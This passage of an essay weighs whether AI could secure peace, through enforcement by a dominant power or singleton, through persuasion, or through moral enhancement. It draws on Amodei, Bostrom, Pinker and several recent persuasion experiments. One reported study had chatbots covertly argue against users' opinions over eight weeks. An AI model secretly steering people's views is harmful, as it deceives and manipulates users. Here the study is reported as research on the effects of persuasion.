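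Fixed ranks need not make most people unhappy, because there can be many rankings. Ten people with ten different hobbies can each come first at something. Frank wrote an early book on the subject, *Choosing the Right Pond*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, observes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that most people are not the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind much. Wealth and leisure would give people more pursuits to choose from.

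States have less choice about how they compete, because a country that gives up military competition for poetry may have a neighbour that keeps arming. If AI made weapons ten times cheaper, ten rivals could each buy ten times as many and remain in the same order of strength.

Amodei hopes that AI will defeat most diseases and lift billions of people out of poverty within five to ten years of becoming powerful enough. But he does not expect peace to follow automatically. Even if all that goes well, he writes, "humans are still a threat to each other." He sees "no strong reason" to think that AI will inherently promote peace as it does health, because both sides of a conflict can use it. If anything, he worries that it will help autocrats with propaganda and surveillance.

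### A power that could enforce every promise

Hobbes's remedy for fear was a ruler strong enough to punish anyone who broke an agreement. Such a ruler would also solve the commitment problem, in which a declining state attacks because its rival can't make a binding promise to be generous later. Within countries, the remedy seems to have worked. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Steven Pinker reports that homicide rates in Europe fell at least tenfold between the late Middle Ages and the twentieth century, and he attributes much of the decline to stronger states. Hobbes did not propose a ruler over kings. He thought kings faced each other like gladiators but that their subjects could still get on with their work.

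The atomic bomb made that harder to believe. In November 1945 Albert Einstein proposed in *The Atlantic* that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union form a world government with power over all military matters. The philosopher Bertrand Russell also wanted an international authority, and thought the Americans should use their nuclear monopoly to make the Soviet Union accept one. In the debate that Aaronson hosted in 2022, Pinker used both men as evidence that brilliance in one field does not carry over to others. He called Einstein's proposal "not exactly prescient or practicable", and said an AI version of Russell would need only nanoseconds to recommend threatening the Soviet Union with nuclear bombs.

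Einstein's diagnosis was better than Pinker suggests, since it matches the modern theory that some wars happen because there is no enforcer. But he was wrong to say that only a world government could prevent humanity from destroying itself. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and there has been no nuclear war in the 77 years since. If the risk had been 5 per cent a year, the chance of lasting that long would have been about 2 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, it would have been 46 per cent. The record is therefore strong evidence against imminent destruction, but compatible with a risk of 1 per cent a year, which adds up to 63 per cent over a century.

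Russell's proposal depended on a similar guess. Suppose his ultimatum had a 50 per cent chance of starting a war that killed 20 million people, and waiting until both sides had the bomb had a 30 per cent chance of leading to a war that killed 500 million. The expected deaths would be 10 million from the ultimatum and 150 million from waiting. If the chance of the later war was only 1 per cent, the expected deaths from waiting would fall to 5 million, and the ultimatum would be the worse choice. Russell later said he had expected the Soviet government to give way, though he accepted that nobody should make such a threat without being ready to carry it out.

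Two men are also a small sample. Pinker could have added John von Neumann, one of the geniuses Aaronson had imagined speeding up, who favoured attacking the Soviet Union. But people who were not geniuses had similar ideas. In 1949 more than a hundred members of the US Congress, including John F. Kennedy and Gerald Ford, sponsored a resolution in favour of turning the United Nations into a world federation. To show that brilliant people have no better political judgement than everybody else, Pinker would have to compare the two groups. His examples do show that someone can be superb at physics or logic and unreliable about politics. That is a good reason not to call a sped-up Einstein superintelligent. By Bostrom's definition, a superintelligence would have to be superb at politics too, and AI forecasters already match the best human forecasters on questions that include politics.

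Einstein's greater difficulty was getting others to agree to world government. In 1947 four leading Soviet scientists told him in an open letter that it was a cover for American capitalists who wanted to dominate the world. They might have said the same of a cleverer proposal from the United States.

### Who would control the enforcer?

Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can defeat any threat to its position. The agency could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI. Superintelligence would make a singleton much easier to run, because it could watch every weapons factory and respond to a violation within minutes.

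Amodei's plan for peace stops short of that, but it also relies on superior force. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he recommended an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies takes the lead in AI and keeps advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use its military superiority to pressure rivals and offer them a share in AI's benefits, until they did better by joining than by competing. He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when liberal democracy seemed to have won. In a June 2026 essay, he still hoped the whole world would eventually join, but specified that each country would keep full authority over its own affairs. Such a coalition could defend its members against outsiders, but it could not force them to keep their promises to each other.

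The plan could also provoke the war it is supposed to prevent. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that Amodei ignores the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look like aggression to another. The commitment problem also gives rivals a reason to attack early. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay arguing that the AI industry should slow down, which also asked Washington not to sell powerful chips to China. China's response was discouraging, and much like the one Einstein got. Stan (2026) reported it under the headline *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

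In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei says more about the danger from the enforcers themselves, describing how one country's lead in AI could produce a global totalitarian dictatorship. Today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. An army of drones would not refuse, so he fears that too few people would have their "fingers on the button". He considers the Chinese Communist Party the greatest risk, but he also lists democracies and AI companies. He wants firm limits on what democratic governments may do with AI, and suggests that branches other than the executive might help oversee its military use.

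Those limits make sense while courts, voters and rival countries can enforce them, but a singleton, by definition, has nothing above it to do so. Immanuel Kant made a related objection in 1795, when he preferred a federation of free states to a universal monarchy because he expected the monarchy to become a soulless despotism. He also expected it to collapse, though an AI might prevent that. Einstein admitted he feared the tyranny of a world government, but said he feared another war more. That choice was reasonable if people could eventually overthrow a tyranny, but it is much less attractive if they never could.

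Even a benevolent enforcer might only postpone a conflict. Josip Broz Tito's government suppressed Yugoslavia's rival nationalists after 1945, but the country broke up in a series of wars that began in 1991, eleven years after he died. The decades of peace were worth a great deal to the people who lived through them, but the disputes remained. France and Germany made better use of the same years. American troops and money gave both countries enough security to stop preparing for war with each other, and their governments built shared institutions. Hardly anyone now thinks that American troops are what keeps the two countries from fighting.

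### Persuading people out of hatred

An AI might make enforcement unnecessary by persuading people not to fight. In the largest experiments so far, AI has changed many opinions for a short time.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 19 language models could change the minds of 76,977 British adults on political issues. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human experts over 18,978 conversations. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers, on a 100-point scale. Its advantage seems to have come from writing more and faster. When the researchers limited it to a person's speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. The number of claims it made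 predicted its success better than the number of accurate claims.

*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies of hostility between Democrats and Republicans, with 3,960 American participants from the two parties. Many people avoid talking to supporters of the other party. Participants would have spent almost ten minutes contemplating their own death to avoid a three-minute discussion of immigration with a human opponent, but only about five minutes to avoid one with a chatbot that presented the opponents' views. Talking to such a chatbot corrected some false beliefs about the other party and made people feel warmer towards it.

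| Experiment | What the AI tried to change | Effect straight afterwards | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Political opinions | About 9 to 12 points out of 100 for leading models | 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Political opinions | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Donations from a £1 bonus | 21 pence more | Undetectable after about 4.5 months |
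| Lira Luttges and colleagues, 2026 | Democrats' warmth towards Republicans | 0.46 standard deviations | 0.05 after a week, too small to distinguish from zero |

When Lira Luttges and colleagues pooled the last result with an earlier experiment, a small effect of 0.12 standard deviations was still there after a week. But American party politics is very different from war. *GroupEnvoy* (2026) cites an experiment in a setting closer to war, in which an AI facilitator reduced prejudice between ethnic groups in Afghanistan.

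In most of these experiments, researchers paid people to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer to ordinary life by giving 3,160 Americans a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, some people's chatbots quietly argued against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation moved another group's opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much. The chatbot found a chance to argue in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten people never encountered its arguments. Those who had the persuasive version also thought it more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

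An AI that argued for peace would have the same trouble if people suspected the enemy had built it. DiGiuseppe and Robison report in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) that chatbots are less persuasive when people see them as politically biased.

Getting people to act is different from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked people to sign real petitions, one of them on nuclear disarmament. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another, mostly among people who already supported the cause. AI could therefore help a peace movement get its sympathisers to act, but a party that wanted war could use it the same way.

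These results suggest that AI would struggle to brainwash people or talk them out of wars. They may not apply to a superintelligence. Amodei worries about AI that gets to know someone over years and gradually shapes all of their opinions, which nobody has tested.

### Changing people more deeply

In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that human morality evolved in small groups, where people cared about those near them and could do only limited harm. Technology now lets a few people kill millions, so Persson and Savulescu think we should go beyond persuasion and look for drugs or other biological means to make people more altruistic and just. In a paper published the same year, they imagined a "God Machine" that monitors everyone's thoughts but leaves people free unless they are about to do something gravely immoral, such as murder, in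 which case it changes their minds.

No existing drug comes close to removing greed or the will to fight, and trying to make people kinder could backfire. Some researchers hoped the hormone oxytocin would do this, but in experiments published in 2010, Carsten De Dreu and colleagues found that it made men more generous to their own group and readier to act against a rival group they feared. Later researchers have questioned how reliable oxytocin experiments are. Even so, people can be kind to their own side and still go to war, and soldiers are often very kind to their comrades.

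A government would also have a reason not to be the first to treat its people. In the territory example, A would fight rather than accept less than 50. If a treatment made A's people dread war so much that they counted its harm as 50 instead of 10, A would accept as little as 10, and B could keep 90. Both countries would have to change together, and each would need proof that the other had done so.

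Many people object that changing someone is not the same as solving their problem. A drug that made El Salvador's peasants content with their landlords might have prevented the fighting, but the landlords would have kept treating them badly. Defenders of moral enhancement reply that schools and laws change people too. British gentlemen used to fight duels over insults, until the law, newspapers and new ideas of good manners made duelling look criminal and then ridiculous. Most people would agree that this change in attitudes solved the problem.

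Both sides seem to be right about their own example. The duellists' desire to fight was itself the problem, while the peasants were angry about something that other people could have put right. Changing what people want is therefore a better answer to vanity and revenge than to injustice. The method also matters, because a pupil can reject a teacher's argument, but nobody can argue with a drug or with a chatbot whose purpose is secret. People would have to agree beforehand, since someone whom a drug has made content will probably be content with the drug. But the people keenest to fight are the least likely to volunteer.

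Medical treatment avoids some of these objections because people want it for their own benefit. Amodei suspects that better mental health would ease many social problems, including some that look political. He notes that people with better mental health are less likely to support authoritarian leaders. That is only a correlation, but treating depression would be worthwhile even if it didn't prevent any wars.

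### Peace without agreement

People with plenty of money and excellent mental health would still want incompatible things. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) and later essays that some of the highest human values conflict, so nobody can have all of them in full. In his example, complete freedom for wolves means death for the lambs. On this view, no intelligence, however much it knew, could find an arrangement that satisfies everyone completely. Berlin also thought the search for one was dangerous, because people who believe in a perfect and final solution will accept any sacrifice to reach it.

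Amodei is more hopeful. He thinks simple ideas about fairness, cooperation and autonomy are hard to argue with and tend to lead people towards democracy and the rule of law. Berlin could have accepted all three values and replied that they conflict. For example, a religious community may claim the autonomy to educate its daughters differently from its sons, while its critics consider this unfair. A superintelligence might find a compromise that both sides prefer to the current law, but someone would still lose something valuable.

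If Berlin was right, people could reach complete agreement only by ceasing to care about some of these values. Peace requires much less. In Fearon's model, the two sides can avoid war without agreeing about who deserves the territory, as long as they have a division that each prefers to fighting and a reason to trust that the division will last.

People have found such terms even for sacred places. A quarrel between Catholic and Orthodox Christians over holy sites in Palestine helped start the Crimean War in 1853. Six denominations still share the Church of the Holy Sepulchre in Jerusalem under rules that the Ottoman government confirmed at about that time, though they have not settled who ought to own it. A wooden ladder has stood on a ledge above the entrance since the eighteenth century because no denomination may move it without the others' consent. In 2008 Greek and Armenian monks fought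 inside the church, and the police had to separate them.
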